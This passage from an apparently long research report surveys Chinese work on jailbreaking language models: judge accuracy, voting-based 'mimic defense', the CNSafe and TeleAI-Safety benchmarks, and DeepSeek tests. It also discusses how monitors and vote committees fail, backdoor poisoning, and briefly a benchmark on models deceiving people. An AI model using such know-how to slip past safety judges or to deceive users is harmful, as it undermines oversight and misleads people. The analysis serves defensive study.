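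The number of tries can matter even more. Suppose an attack has a 4% chance of working on each try. If the tries are independent and a researcher makes 25 on each question, counting the question as broken if any try works, the expected success rate is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64%, and either figure would accurately describe the attack.

Judges also make mistakes. If a judge flags 60 of 100 attempts as successes and about 80% of its flags are right, only about 48 of those attempts succeeded, so a reported success rate of 60% would be about 12 points higher than the flags support. The true total may be above 48, since the judge could have missed some successes. If it catches 90% of them, the total is 48 / 0.9, or about 53.

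*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on judges. Mu ran six widely used judges on the same replies and compared their verdicts with human verdicts. Five of the six need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that differences between them would come from their instructions and procedures.

Huang and colleagues built one of the two test sets. It has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to jailbreak attempts, and none of the replies contains an obvious refusal phrase. People counted only 73 of them (22%) as real successes. In the rest, the model didn't refuse but also didn't properly answer the question. A judge that only looked for refusals would have reported a success rate close to 100%.

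More sophisticated judges did much better. Mu reports percentages, from which it is possible to work out the approximate counts.

| Judge | Replies flagged | Flags that were right | Successes missed | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73 | n/a | n/a | 22% |
| JADES | 77 | 67 | 6 | 23% |
| StrongReject | 80 | 65 | 8 | 24% |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 55 | 18 | 26% |

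Only 64.7% of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge marked as successful attacks were actually successful. Its overall success rate was just four percentage points too high, because its 30 false alarms were partly offset by 18 misses. The judge is therefore more reliable for estimating how often an attack works than for collecting successful replies to study.

The errors won't always cancel out as closely as they did here. On this set, the JailbreakBench judge correctly identified about 75% of real successes and wrongly flagged about 12% of failures as successes. If those rates held elsewhere, a new defense that reduced the true success rate from 22% to 2% would look mediocre, because the measured rate would fall only from 26% to 13%. A strong attack that really worked 60% of the time would appear to work 50% of the time. A mediocre judge therefore makes weak attacks look stronger than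 they are and strong ones look weaker. The error rates would probably also change with the attack, which could make even comparisons using a single judge unfair.

JADES performed best on both test sets. It breaks the forbidden question into smaller ones and scores the reply on each. StrongReject came second. It first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. The two judges that ask a language model for one overall verdict did noticeably worse. A judge seems to need some structure to avoid overrating replies that merely sound cooperative.

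A judge's measured accuracy also depends on who tests it and which language model they use. Huang and colleagues reported that their own judge, also called JailMeter, was 97.27% accurate on their set of replies. Mu tested judges on the same replies but used a different language model to do the judging, and no judge scored above 95.2%.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. In Mu's other set, three annotators labeled each of 400 replies as failed, partly successful or successful. Their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is good but shows some disagreement. Mu then counted partial successes as successes, whereas Huang and colleagues had counted them as failures. Both sets are entirely in English, so Mu's results are weak evidence about how well these judges would handle replies in Chinese.

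The methods that Tao and colleagues review call for extra caution because an automated search keeps whatever its judge scores highly. If the same judge is then used to measure the results, the search will have favored replies that the judge wrongly counts as successes, along with replies that really answer the question. Tao and colleagues may well be right that optimization beats handwritten prompts, but the claim is most convincing where one study tried both kinds on the same model and had people check a sample. The common benchmarks they call for would help, as long as they specify the judge and the number of tries as well as the questions.

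### The same subject at Shanghai Jiao Tong University

*Jailbreak Attack for Large Language Models* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) is a survey that covers much of the same material as the Army Engineering University team's survey and appeared two years earlier. A Chinese journal index lists all five authors at the cybersecurity school of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which is outside the PLA and the Seven Sons. Comparing the two surveys is a useful check on whether a military affiliation changes how researchers write.

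Its abstract describes jailbreaks as an emerging threat that can bypass a model's security mechanisms, weaken its alignment and lead it to produce harmful output. Tao and colleagues call jailbreaks a critical challenge and say they bypass alignment. Both teams present the attacker as someone to stop, and neither abstract mentions an army, a foreign country or national security.

Li and colleagues list misuse, hijacking and leakage as harms, and identify chatbots and applications built on language models as the things at risk. The abstract by Tao and colleagues lists no harms and identifies no particular victim. It is mostly about how well methods work, and its stated aim is to help balance security and performance "in adversarial settings". Machine learning researchers routinely use "adversarial" for any input designed to cause an error, so the phrase need not be military.

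The Chinese and English abstracts of the Shanghai survey also differ. The Chinese abstract refers to weakening 价值观对齐 ("value alignment"), where the English has "safety alignment". Someone reading only the English would miss the reference to values, a word with both political and ethical uses in China. The authors don't say which sense they meant.

Li and colleagues sort attacks by whether people design them, a language model generates them, or an optimization procedure finds them. They put genetic algorithms in the optimization group, and fuzzing and prompts that a helper model repeatedly revises in the model-generated group. Tao and colleagues treat all three methods as optimization, and present their four families as the first systematic taxonomy of jailbreak methods. The grouping is the main novelty, since all the families except reinforcement learning were already in the Shanghai survey's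 summary tables.

Li and colleagues divide defenses into measures inside the model and measures around it, and compare their advantages and drawbacks. For future work, they suggest research on images and other media, on editing a model's weights directly, and on systems of several models. Tao and colleagues are instead interested in adaptive defenses and common tests. The difference could be due to where the authors work, but two more years of attacks and incompatible results could explain it just as easily.

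Newer surveys help separate the effect of publication date from that of the institution. *大语言模型越狱攻击* (2025), a jailbreak survey in Xi'an Jiaotong University's research listings, warns of output that violates usage guidelines, ethics or the law. *面向大语言模型的越狱攻击与防御综述*, a survey by Liang, He and colleagues with a Beihang co-author, also raises ethical concerns. The abstract from the Army Engineering University does not mention ethics or law. One abstract is not enough to tell whether this reflects a real difference in emphasis or only its focus on search algorithms instead of jailbreaks in general.

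Jiang and colleagues published their survey a year after the Shanghai survey, in the same journal, and cite it in their account of jailbreaks. All three teams had grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China.

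## Endogenous security: a defense design from a PLA university

Most defenses against jailbreaks respond to known attacks. Wu Jiangxing, an engineer who spent many years at the PLA's Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou, assumes that there will always be unknown ones. He wants security to come from a system's structure, with several differently built components doing the same job and checking one another. He developed the idea for computer networks, and other researchers have since tried it on AI models.

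### Flaws that nobody can remove

A cyberattack usually needs an attacker outside the system and a flaw inside it. Wu (2022) argues in *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security* that engineers can never remove all the flaws. Larger programs contain more of them, no known method finds them all, and long global supply chains give people many chances to plant backdoors. Patches and virus scanners mostly deal with known problems, and each new security product brings flaws of its own.

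Wu also doubts that a purely domestic supply chain would solve the problem. He considers it almost impossible for one country to control every link, and wants security to depend less on where each part comes from. His approach differs from Xi's call for "autonomously controllable" chips and software, although a country could pursue both.

His alternative rests on what he calls the "relatively correct axiom", which says that everyone makes mistakes, but many people who do the same task independently will rarely make the same one. Aircraft engineers have applied this to flight controllers since the 1970s, using several dissimilar computers and a vote. Wu thinks that works well against random failures but less well against attackers, because the computers never change, so an attacker can keep probing them and reuse any attack that works. He therefore adds constant change and calls the result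 dynamic heterogeneous redundancy (DHR), or "mimic defense" when it is used in cybersecurity.

### How the design works

*An Input-Aware Mimic Defense Theory and its Practice* (2022) divides the design into five parts. A pool holds many versions of a component, which do the same job but differ in structure. A scheduler picks a few versions to run as the online set. An input agent sends every request to each member of that set, and the members process it separately. An arbiter then compares their outputs and decides which answer to release.

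Suppose a ticket website runs on three servers with different operating systems, and an attacker exploits an unknown flaw in one of them to change a price. The other two servers return the correct price and outvote it, so the defenders don't need to know about the flaw beforehand. The scheduler then replaces the outvoted server with another version from the pool. It also changes the set from time to time, even without an alarm, so that what an attacker learns about the system goes out of date.

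Wu calls this kind of disagreement a "differential-mode" event. In a "common-mode" event, enough components give the same wrong answer to win the vote, and the arbiter detects only agreement. Wu admits that his design can't completely prevent common-mode events, but he expects them to be extremely rare and hard to repeat, since an attacker would have to hit several different, changing targets in the same way at the same time.

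### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose an attack has a 0.2 chance of fooling each of three models, and the models fail independently. The attack wins a majority if it fools two or all three models, which has a probability of 3(0.2²)(0.8) + 0.2³ = 0.104, so the vote cuts the risk almost in half. But if the models all fail on the same inputs, the probability stays at 0.2 and the two extra models don't reduce the risk.

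| Chance of fooling one model | Chance of fooling a majority, independent failures | Chance of fooling a majority, identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 60% |

The bottom row matters for jailbreaks because some studies report success rates well above 50%. At such rates, a majority vote among independent models makes an attack slightly more likely to succeed.

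If the models fail identically on half of all attacks and independently on the other half, an attack that succeeds against each model 20% of the time would succeed against a majority about 15% of the time.

Adding models helps only if their failures are largely independent. If an attack succeeds against each model 20% of the time, it fools a majority of five independent models 5.8% of the time, and that rate approaches zero as more models are added. Wu adapts two theorems of this kind from Claude Shannon's work on sending messages over noisy channels. Both assume that disturbances arrive at random. Wu acknowledges that network attacks are clearly not random, so the theorems are weak evidence about an attacker who chooses inputs deliberately.

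The advantage also shrinks when an attacker can try repeatedly. Each attempt has a 10.4% chance of beating the three-model system, so the chance that at least one of 25 independent attempts succeeds is about 94%. Changing the models makes a successful attack harder to reuse, but attackers can still look for a new one.

### Tests on image models

*Harnessing dynamic heterogeneous redundancy to empower deep learning safety and security* (Zhang, Chen, Huang et al., 2024) describes the main application to AI. The team comes from six institutions, including the Information Engineering University and a national research center for switching systems, both in Zhengzhou. The corresponding author works at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing.

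In one experiment, the team processed about 10,000 images in several ways, for example by extracting edges or textures, and trained a separate model on each version. An attack could push its target's accuracy below 1% while other models stayed above 90%, which is close to the case where models fail independently. In a harder test, the team attacked all the models in an ensemble at once, as if they were a single model. Accuracy fell, although the team's training method still did better than two earlier ways of making ensembles diverse.

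Another test used a printed patch that hides a person from object-detection software. The team designed the patch to fool one of three detectors, and it also fooled a second, but the third detected the person. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence for the ensemble, but a simple majority vote would have missed the person.

The team also organized a hacking contest with an ensemble as a target, and reports that the ensemble resisted the attacks. Contestants could see only one of the ensemble's models. The contest was therefore a reasonable test of whether attacks on one model also work on the others, but a poor test of how well the ensemble resists someone who knows the whole system.

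Some of the experiments did involve language. The team removed backdoors from BERT, a small language model used here to classify text, by cleaning three copies in different ways and training a single model to imitate them. The finished system has only that one model, so it doesn't use voting. Zhang and colleagues say they have mostly tested the value of diversity, and they leave jailbreaks to future research.

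### Do language models fail together?

Zhang and colleagues accept that an input that fools one model often fools others. They still favor voting because different models tend to make different mistakes. If one model labels an altered picture of a cat as a dog and another labels it as a toaster, the wrong answers split the vote.

This argument is much weaker for jailbreaks. A safety decision often has only two outcomes, to answer or to refuse, so two models that are both wrong about the same prompt will make the same mistake.

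Language models also have overlapping training text and similar training methods, and some learn from the outputs of others. Researchers have found that automatically generated jailbreaks can transfer between models, though the Army Engineering University team reports that attacks built with access to one model's weights often fail on others. Language models therefore probably fall between the two columns of the table. An attacker who can query the whole committee would push them toward the right-hand column, because a search can keep the prompts that fool a majority.

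The closest test on modern language models is *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University, a civilian university in Shanghai. It uses voting to judge replies rather than to write them. Three small models each decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and the majority wins. This avoids having to compare free-text answers, which can look completely different even when both are good.

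The team gave 5,000 prompts to five chatbots and tried all 20 possible three-judge committees from a pool of six. It compared them with a committee of three copies of one judge, Llama 3.1 8B. In each cell below, the first figure is the median for the mixed committees and the second is for the three copies.

| Chatbot | Flags that were right | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
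| GLM-4-9B | 52.5% / 43.6% | 43.6% / 49.6% | 3.5% / 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 28.7% / 23.6% | 41.4% / 51.4% | 4.7% / 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 8.6% / 8.9% | 21.6% / 30.6% | 2.9% / 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.1% / 32.8% | 49.5% / 37.9% | 10.8% / 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% / 34.0% | 68.2% / 36.6% | 12.9% / 4.8% |

On the GLM chatbots, the mixed committees raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful replies. On the Qwen chatbots it was the other way around. The mixed committees did not do better on both of the first two measures for any chatbot. Variety seems to have changed the tradeoff between misses and false alarms without clearly improving it. The comparison is also imperfect, since three copies of a different judge might have scored better or worse than Llama.

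Some cases do fit Wu's theory. In one, phi-4 wrote a story about humiliating a boy, which the reference judge considered harmful. All three Llama copies passed it, but the other two judges in a mixed committee flagged it. The chance that a reply was harmful also rose with each additional vote to flag it, most sharply between one vote and two.

The correct labels came from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The team compared 100 of them with another AI model's labels and found 99 matches, but only nine of those replies were harmful according to either model. Chen and colleagues describe their system as a way to decide which replies need closer review, not as a complete guardrail. They also say it isn't full DHR, because the committee never changes. Nobody tested attacks on the judges, so we don't know from this study how often one attack would fool most of them.

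### Similar ideas elsewhere

Western researchers have worked on most of the same ideas. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019), at Google Brain, recommended models that change each time they run, so that an attacker can't keep exploiting the same model mistake. He gave only a simple example and did not offer it as a working defense. In *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) designed a language model system whose answers agree with the outputs of several candidate models.

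Voting is more reliable when nobody is attacking. *NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025), from a team at American and Indonesian universities, combines different neural networks to protect against memory errors. A random error in one network's memory is unlikely to appear in another's. Engineers often use identical copies to handle such errors, and *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) includes both identical and equivalent backups in its guidelines. Identical copies help when a machine breaks, but a jailbreak that works on one will usually work on the rest.

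The most mathematically similar method comes from *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai et al., 2025). It picks a model at random, takes an answer from it, and calculates how likely each model was to give that answer. It then accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all the likelihoods, where *s* is the number of models assumed to be safe. After too many rejections, it declines to answer. For example, if two of three models are assumed safe, and one model has a 0.30 probability of giving an answer while the other two each have a 0.01 probability, the method accepts that answer about 9% of the time. If all three are equally likely to give the answer, the method always accepts it.

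Unlike a simple majority vote, the method can decline, which is useful. But it still depends on enough of the models being safe, and *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2026) identifies a serious weakness when someone deliberately manipulates the unsafe ones. The paper proposes a version that excludes models found to be unsafe, similar to Wu's replacement step.

Layered defense is more common in practice. A company might combine refusal training with a filter on questions and another on answers, and block a request if any layer flags it. If three layers each miss 20% of attacks independently, only 0.8% get past all three, compared with 10.4% for a majority vote. Layering also causes more false alarms. If each layer wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests, together they block about 14%. Layers can also miss the same attacks. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey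 about robots and similar systems, warns that a monitor can inherit the errors of the system it watches if both rely on the same internal model.

### What a vote doesn't catch

Wu's design handles a component that behaves differently from the others, but not a flawed objective that all of them share. Suppose a film studio asks three chatbots from different companies to assess a bad script, and all three companies trained their models on ratings from people who liked flattery. All three praise the script, and the arbiter reports a unanimous result. Replacing one of them with a fourth chatbot trained in the same way wouldn't help.

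Prompt injection can cause a similar failure, because every component reads the same web page and the instruction planted in it. The design also protects only the running system, not the models in it. If one component has open weights, an attacker can run it without the committee. The arbiter is another weak point, because it may need its own language model to compare long written answers, and an attacker could target that model.

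### Two meanings of "endogenous"

Wu uses "endogenous" to describe both a system's built-in flaws ("endogenous security problems") and protection that comes from its structure ("endogenous safety and security"). Both uses appear in a speech he gave in Chengdu in January 2026, which Ma (2026) reported for the Global Times in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*. Wu said that most current AI problems were endogenous failures with no attacker, so attack-and-defense exercises were of little use for them. He proposed building safety into AI, with trusted safety ratings like those for cars.

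Chinese governance documents generally use "endogenous" to describe risks rather than defenses. Since its first version in 2024, TC260's national framework has separated risks inherent to AI from risks in its application, as the China Media Project explains.

*Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (2026), by Jia, Zhang and colleagues, with Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University as last author, uses the same two terms. In this paper, an endogenous risk arises without malicious interference, while an application risk requires someone to deliberately attack or misuse the model. The paper therefore classifies jailbreaks as application risks, whereas TC260's 2026 framework lists them among the inherent risks. In Wu's theory, a jailbreak would be an outside attack on an endogenous flaw.

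The English terms add to the confusion. In their abstract, Jia and colleagues translate their two categories as "internal safety" and "application security", although both use the Chinese word *anquan*. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), an English-language survey, uses "intrinsic security" for weaknesses of the model itself, including vulnerability to attack.

Jia and colleagues built their framework from 523 cases dated 2021 to 2024. They classified 255 as endogenous and 268 as application risks, then sorted them into nine categories and 28 types. The endogenous categories are hallucination, bias, unclear limits on what a model can do, and leaks of private or sensitive information. The application categories are corrupted training, adversarial examples, prompt manipulation, abuse of the service and theft of information. The cases came from research papers as well as incident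 reports, so the nearly even split doesn't show how often each kind of risk occurs in practice.

The team scores each risk from 1 to 9 on five measures. Impact is 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × users affected, and likelihood is 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × ease of exploitation + 0.2 × discoverability. In one example, a search engine's chatbot answered questions about common prescription drugs, and experts thought 22% of the answers could lead to serious harm or death. The team rated this a high risk, with scores of 9 for impact and 7.2 for likelihood.

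The scoring table gives a well-hidden risk a low discoverability score, which lowers its estimated likelihood, but the discussion of hallucinations treats being hard to notice as a reason to rate the risk as more severe.

For high-risk systems that can take actions, Jia and colleagues recommend several layers of defense, including analysis of what a request means, monitoring for unusual behavior and strict limits on access. They don't recommend Wu's architecture, but their own research method resembles it. Six language models labeled each case, software measured how closely they agreed, and three human experts reviewed only the cases with too much disagreement. In a trial on 100 cases, a standard measure of agreement rose from 0.74 with human labeling alone to 0.89 with this method. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and if all six models made the same mistake, the case would not have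 gone to the experts.

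## Beihang and other defense-industry universities

Aishan Liu, a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing, co-authored a survey of jailbreaks, a review of the risks of models that handle images and sound, and an early safety test of DeepSeek's models. Beihang is one of the Seven Sons of National Defense, and ASPI ranks it in the global top ten for several critical technologies, including drones. All three papers are about general-purpose models of the kind companies offer to the public.

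### A jailbreak survey and a multimodal review

The jailbreak survey appeared in September 2024 in a Chinese journal, the *Journal of Cyber Security*. Liang and colleagues thought that earlier reviews mostly described attacks and neglected how they relate to one another, and that the lack of a thorough evaluation framework had held back defenses. Their 31-page survey covers the strengths and weaknesses of attacks, defenses for each stage from training to deployment, and a benchmark for measuring how well the defenses work. They want to help developers build "more secure, trustworthy, and ethically aligned" models.

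Liu is the third of six authors and not the corresponding author, so under Concordia AI's test, Liu would not count as having guided this paper.

Beihang had a larger role in the second paper, *Recent progress of the security research for multimodal large models* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which reviews models that work with more than one kind of data, such as text, images and audio. The first and corresponding author, Guo Yuanfang, is at Beihang, as is Liu. The other nine authors work at seven other institutions, so Beihang's fractional share is only 2/11, or 18%, even though it led the paper. One of the nine is at Shenzhen MSU-BIT University, which Beijing Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, founded with Moscow State University. A committee of the China Society of Image and Graphics, a professional society, organized the review.

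Guo and colleagues divide the risks into seven groups. Four involve wrongdoing: adversarial examples, jailbreaks, backdoors and the theft of copyrighted models. The other three, which need no attacker, are hallucination, bias, and poor performance on unfamiliar tasks or styles of data. The English title uses "security" for *anquan*, but an English-speaking researcher would classify almost half of the list as safety, or simply as quality. To illustrate hallucination, the review includes a photo of two boys in a river with a caption supposedly written by a model. The caption mentions a soccer ball that isn't in the photo, describes the water as blood-red and places Tibet's Yarlung Zangbo River in the Arctic.

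Attackers can use images as well as text to jailbreak a model. Guo and colleagues divide multimodal jailbreaks into those that support a written request with a picture whose meaning is obvious and those that rely on small, calculated changes to a picture. Defenders can screen the model's inputs and outputs or retrain it. Screening is quicker to set up but may struggle with complex attacks, while retraining protects the model better but costs more.

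Backdoors are harder to defend against, since Guo and colleagues found no defense that works across the different types. One study in the review made a model noticeably more negative about Joe Biden by poisoning 0.1% of its instruction-tuning data. The review treats this as a technical problem of data quality and does not discuss which governments or parties might want to manipulate a model this way.

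### DeepSeek in Chinese and English

The third paper, *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, March 2025), has the most original data. It tests four models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Five of the nine authors are at Beihang and two are at the AI lab of 360, a Chinese security company. The others are at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

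Two of the four models, V3 and R1, work with text. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes a chain of thought before it answers, and DeepSeek lets users see that text. VL2 interprets images, and Janus-Pro-7B generates them.

For the text models, the team built CNSafe, a set of 3,100 questions in Chinese and English, because they felt that existing tests ignored China's "national conditions and cultural background". They took its five categories and 31 subcategories from TC260-003, the standards committee TC260's basic requirements for generative AI services. They left one category unscored because it needs expert knowledge. That category, the closest of the five to an ordinary engineering failure, covers inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive settings such as medical information, automated control and critical infrastructure.

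GPT-4o and a Chinese model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the replies, and people checked a sample. The team calls the share of unsafe replies an attack success rate, although the basic CNSafe questions contain no jailbreak. The table shows the percentage of direct questions that each model answered unsafely. The averages in the last row weight each category equally.

| Category | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
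|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of core socialist values | 4.5 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 59.5 |
| Discrimination | 14.1 | 21.1 | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4 | 11.2 | 28.0 | 69.0 |
| Infringement of rights | 6.1 | 9.4 | 19.7 | 66.1 |
| Average | 9.3 | 12.9 | 22.5 | 62.2 |

Ying and colleagues report that the rates were 21.7 percentage points higher in English on average, and higher in every category. The average is correct but misleading, because the gap was about 40 points for R1 and less than 4 for V3. V3 even did slightly better in English on commercial misconduct. They suggest that DeepSeek's safety training may not carry over well between languages, which seems plausible for R1. Judges that were stricter in English could also have widened the gap, but then V3's gap would probably be larger.

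The team then combined 1,000 of the questions, from ten subcategories, with three common types of jailbreak. This time people checked all of the DeepSeek replies. V3 failed 95% to 100% of the time in many subcategories, and every time on ethnic hatred and false information in both languages. R1 typically failed 80% to 90% of the time in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English. V3 was therefore less safe than R1 under attack, although it had been safer on direct questions.

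The same tests covered five other Chinese models. On direct questions, Alibaba's Qwen-Max had the lowest average rate (3.6%) and its reasoning model QwQ-32B had the highest (26.6%). Tencent's Hunyuan averaged 3.9% on direct questions but only 1.9% on the jailbreak set, although jailbreaks are meant to raise the rate. Tencent's service may have a filter that recognizes common jailbreaks, in which case the score reflects the service more than the model. The two sets also cover different mixtures of subjects, which may contribute to the difference.

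Ying and colleagues suggest that V3 did badly because DeepSeek neglected safety in its low-cost training. They did not test this, and differences in filtering could explain part of the gap.

The image results also need careful interpretation. VL2 seemed fairly safe on most subjects, but the automated judge had counted many meaningless strings of words or symbols as safe replies. Human readers found these, and the team rightly concluded that the model was failing to understand the pictures. Attacks that put text inside an image succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than those that relied on the picture's meaning, and their success rate reached 40% for economic harm.

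Janus-Pro-7B produced unsafe images for 43.7% of 671 prompts, compared with 39.9% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a Western model. The difference was larger for sexual content, at 74% versus 47%. Janus also readily made fake news pictures, such as one of Donald Trump under arrest.

All these models are now old, but Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the safety organization FAR.AI in May 2026. In *Security Stress Test*, they report that the model refused every direct harmful request, but its safeguards failed 98% to 100% of the time under attack.

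### A benchmark from China Telecom

*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, covering 19 attacks, 29 defenses and 19 judges. All 13 authors list TeleAI, the AI institute of the state-owned operator China Telecom, and one also lists Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons. Splitting that author's share between the two gives Harbin about 4% of the authorship, so the paper is mainly evidence of what China Telecom is working on.

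The benchmark has 342 harmful questions in 12 categories. The results cover 14 models, of which nine are closed American models and five are open. The abstract also gives the number as 14, but the conclusion gives it as 17. The team ran only 15 of the attacks on the closed models, and compared the judges and defenses only on Vicuna-7B, a small and fairly old open model.

| Model | Average attack success rate |
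|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% |
| OpenAI o1 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% |
| Six other closed models | 36% to 42% |
| Two small Qwen models | 37% and 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% |
| Vicuna-7B | 51% |

Chen and colleagues think the closed models generally did better because some attacks set off their providers' content filters. DeepSeek-R1 was unusual in being moderately vulnerable to every attack. The attacks' success rates against it ranged from 38% to 72%, while most models resisted some attacks almost completely.

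The most successful attack on the closed models was the team's own AI agent, which adapts its approach over several turns of conversation. It worked 69% of the time on average, compared with 45% for the runner-up. Researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than other people's, so an outside team should repeat this comparison. The scores also don't indicate how well today's leading models resist attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried in July 2026.

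A defense that stops one attack may do little against another. A filter for unnatural text cut the success rate of one gibberish-based attack on Vicuna from 58% to 3%, but the adaptive agent's rate only from 77% to 55%. (The 55% comes from the paper's results table; its discussion gives 33%.) A simple rewording attack worked 54% of the time with no defense and between 35% and 54% of the time against each of the 29 defenses. Chen and colleagues recommend layered defenses that combine statistical filters with analysis of a request's meaning. They measured only attack success, so a defense that refused every request would have ranked first, and the results don't show how many harmless requests each defense would block.

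Results varied even more by judge than by defense. For one attack, success rates on the same replies ranged from 2% to 98% depending on the judge. The team's own judge, in which several AI agents debate each reply, gave an average success rate of 19% across all the attacks on Vicuna, compared with an average of 51% for all judges. Chen and colleagues see it as a step toward an objective standard. It may be, but none of the 19 judges is human, so the comparison doesn't show whether 19% or 51% is more accurate.

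### Does reasoning make a model less safe?

Both teams concluded that reasoning models are easier to abuse, but they explain this slightly differently. Ying and colleagues think the visible chain of thought gives attackers something to exploit. Chen and colleagues suspect that a model can talk itself into helping by producing intermediate steps that make a harmful request seem justified.

The results provide some support for this. On direct questions, R1's rate averaged over both languages was about 31 points higher than V3's, and QwQ-32B had the worst average of the five other Chinese models. R1 also did much worse than Llama 3.1 in the TeleAI benchmark.

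But V3 did worse than R1 under jailbreaks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that visible reasoning makes models vulnerable. OpenAI's o1 is also a reasoning model, and only Claude did better than it in the TeleAI benchmark. OpenAI hides most of o1's reasoning, so that result counts against Chen's explanation more than Ying's. The comparison of R1 with Llama is also weak, because the models come from different developers and R1 is far larger.

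R1 and V3 are a better pair to compare because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. But their later training differed, and R1's extra training in reasoning could have made it refuse less often whether or not users could see its reasoning. Neither team ran a proper test, which would hold the model fixed and vary only whether it reasons and whether the user can read the reasoning.

### Who or what the papers protect

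Guo and colleagues hope that better security will protect people's "normal work and life". The risks they list also include harm to model owners, whose work others may copy, and to groups that suffer from a model's bias. They open with two commercial incidents, an outage at OpenAI and Samsung employees leaking confidential chip code through ChatGPT.

The DeepSeek test is harder to classify because it borrows its list of harms from a regulator. Of the 29 subcategories the team scored, three clearly concern the state: subverting the regime, harming the nation and splitting the country. They belong to the "core socialist values" category, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, false information and other prohibited content. The remaining 21 cover discrimination (nine), the rights and health of individuals (seven) and business conduct (five), so most of the subcategories are meant to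 protect people and companies.

Both DeepSeek models had their lowest Chinese-language rates in the "core socialist values" category. This is consistent with DeepSeek working hardest on the rules it most needed to follow, but it doesn't show that political questions made the difference, because the category also includes violence and pornography, which most developers try to block. In their abstract, Ying and colleagues identify discrimination and sexual content as the main weaknesses and do not mention politics.

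A developer that follows the test also protects itself, since TC260-003 describes what providers of AI services should do. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) also takes its categories from TC260-003, and warns that the choice of questions and scoring rules will bias the results somewhat.

The legal motive is most explicit in *Jailbreak Attack and Defense of Large Language Models*, an overview on a website of Harbin Engineering University, also one of the Seven Sons. Its Chinese abstract ranks jailbreaks among the most serious threats to language models and says they can cause a provider to violate safety regulations. The paper's presence on the university's website does not show that the authors work there.

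*TeleAI-Safety* draws its 12 risk categories, including "political risk", from a Chinese national standard, China's rules on generative AI and its Cybersecurity Law. Chen and colleagues checked the categories against international lists such as the OWASP Top 10. They took the test questions from existing Western research benchmarks and kept only those that leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 consistently refused. This filter would have removed questions that are illegal to answer in China but that American models answer freely. The benchmark therefore mostly covers prohibitions that Chinese and American developers share, and a model could do well on it and still break Chinese content rules. CNSafe had no such filter, so it is a better test of compliance in China but less useful for comparing models across countries.

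The two tests also differ from FAR.AI's in the harms they cover. FAR.AI concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. None of CNSafe's scored subcategories specifically covers helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer, although they include promoting terrorism. TeleAI has categories for cybersecurity and for violence and terrorism.

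Students at these universities learn about jailbreaks in similar terms. *大语言模型越狱攻击*, a set of seminar slides from December 2024 with the same title as the Xi'an Jiaotong survey, is from a laboratory for information systems and security countermeasures at Beijing Institute of Technology. The master's student who wrote the slides introduces the subject with social risks, potential threats to humanity, bias and misinformation. Despite the military connotation of the laboratory's name, the slides would be ordinary in most computer science departments.

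### Funding notes

Of the three main studies, only the multimodal review has a detailed funding note. Guo and colleagues acknowledge three grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and three from provincial programs in Guangdong and Zhejiang, all of them civilian. The national foundation also runs the joint fund with the nuclear weapons academy CAEP, but grants from its joint funds usually have numbers that begin with "U", and none of the three national grants does.

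Neither the DeepSeek evaluation nor *TeleAI-Safety* has a funding note. China Telecom presumably paid for much of *TeleAI-Safety*, since every author lists its institute. The DeepSeek evaluation may have needed no funding beyond the salaries of the Beihang and 360 researchers, because testing existing models costs far less than training new ones. The missing notes don't rule out defense money, particularly at a university that does so much defense research, but these papers contain no positive evidence of it.

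### When the model is the deceiver

*DeceptionBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines when language models deceive people and what makes them more likely to do it. In most of the other work, the adversary is a person who attacks the model or uses it as a tool. Four of the paper's six authors are at Beihang and the other two are at Tsinghua University. It appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main international conferences on machine learning.

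Huang and colleagues' benchmark tests for deception in 150 scenarios from areas such as the economy, healthcare, education, entertainment and social interaction. They examine both tendencies within the model and outside factors that might influence it. A dangerous but truthful answer, which would fail a jailbreak test, could pass a deception test.

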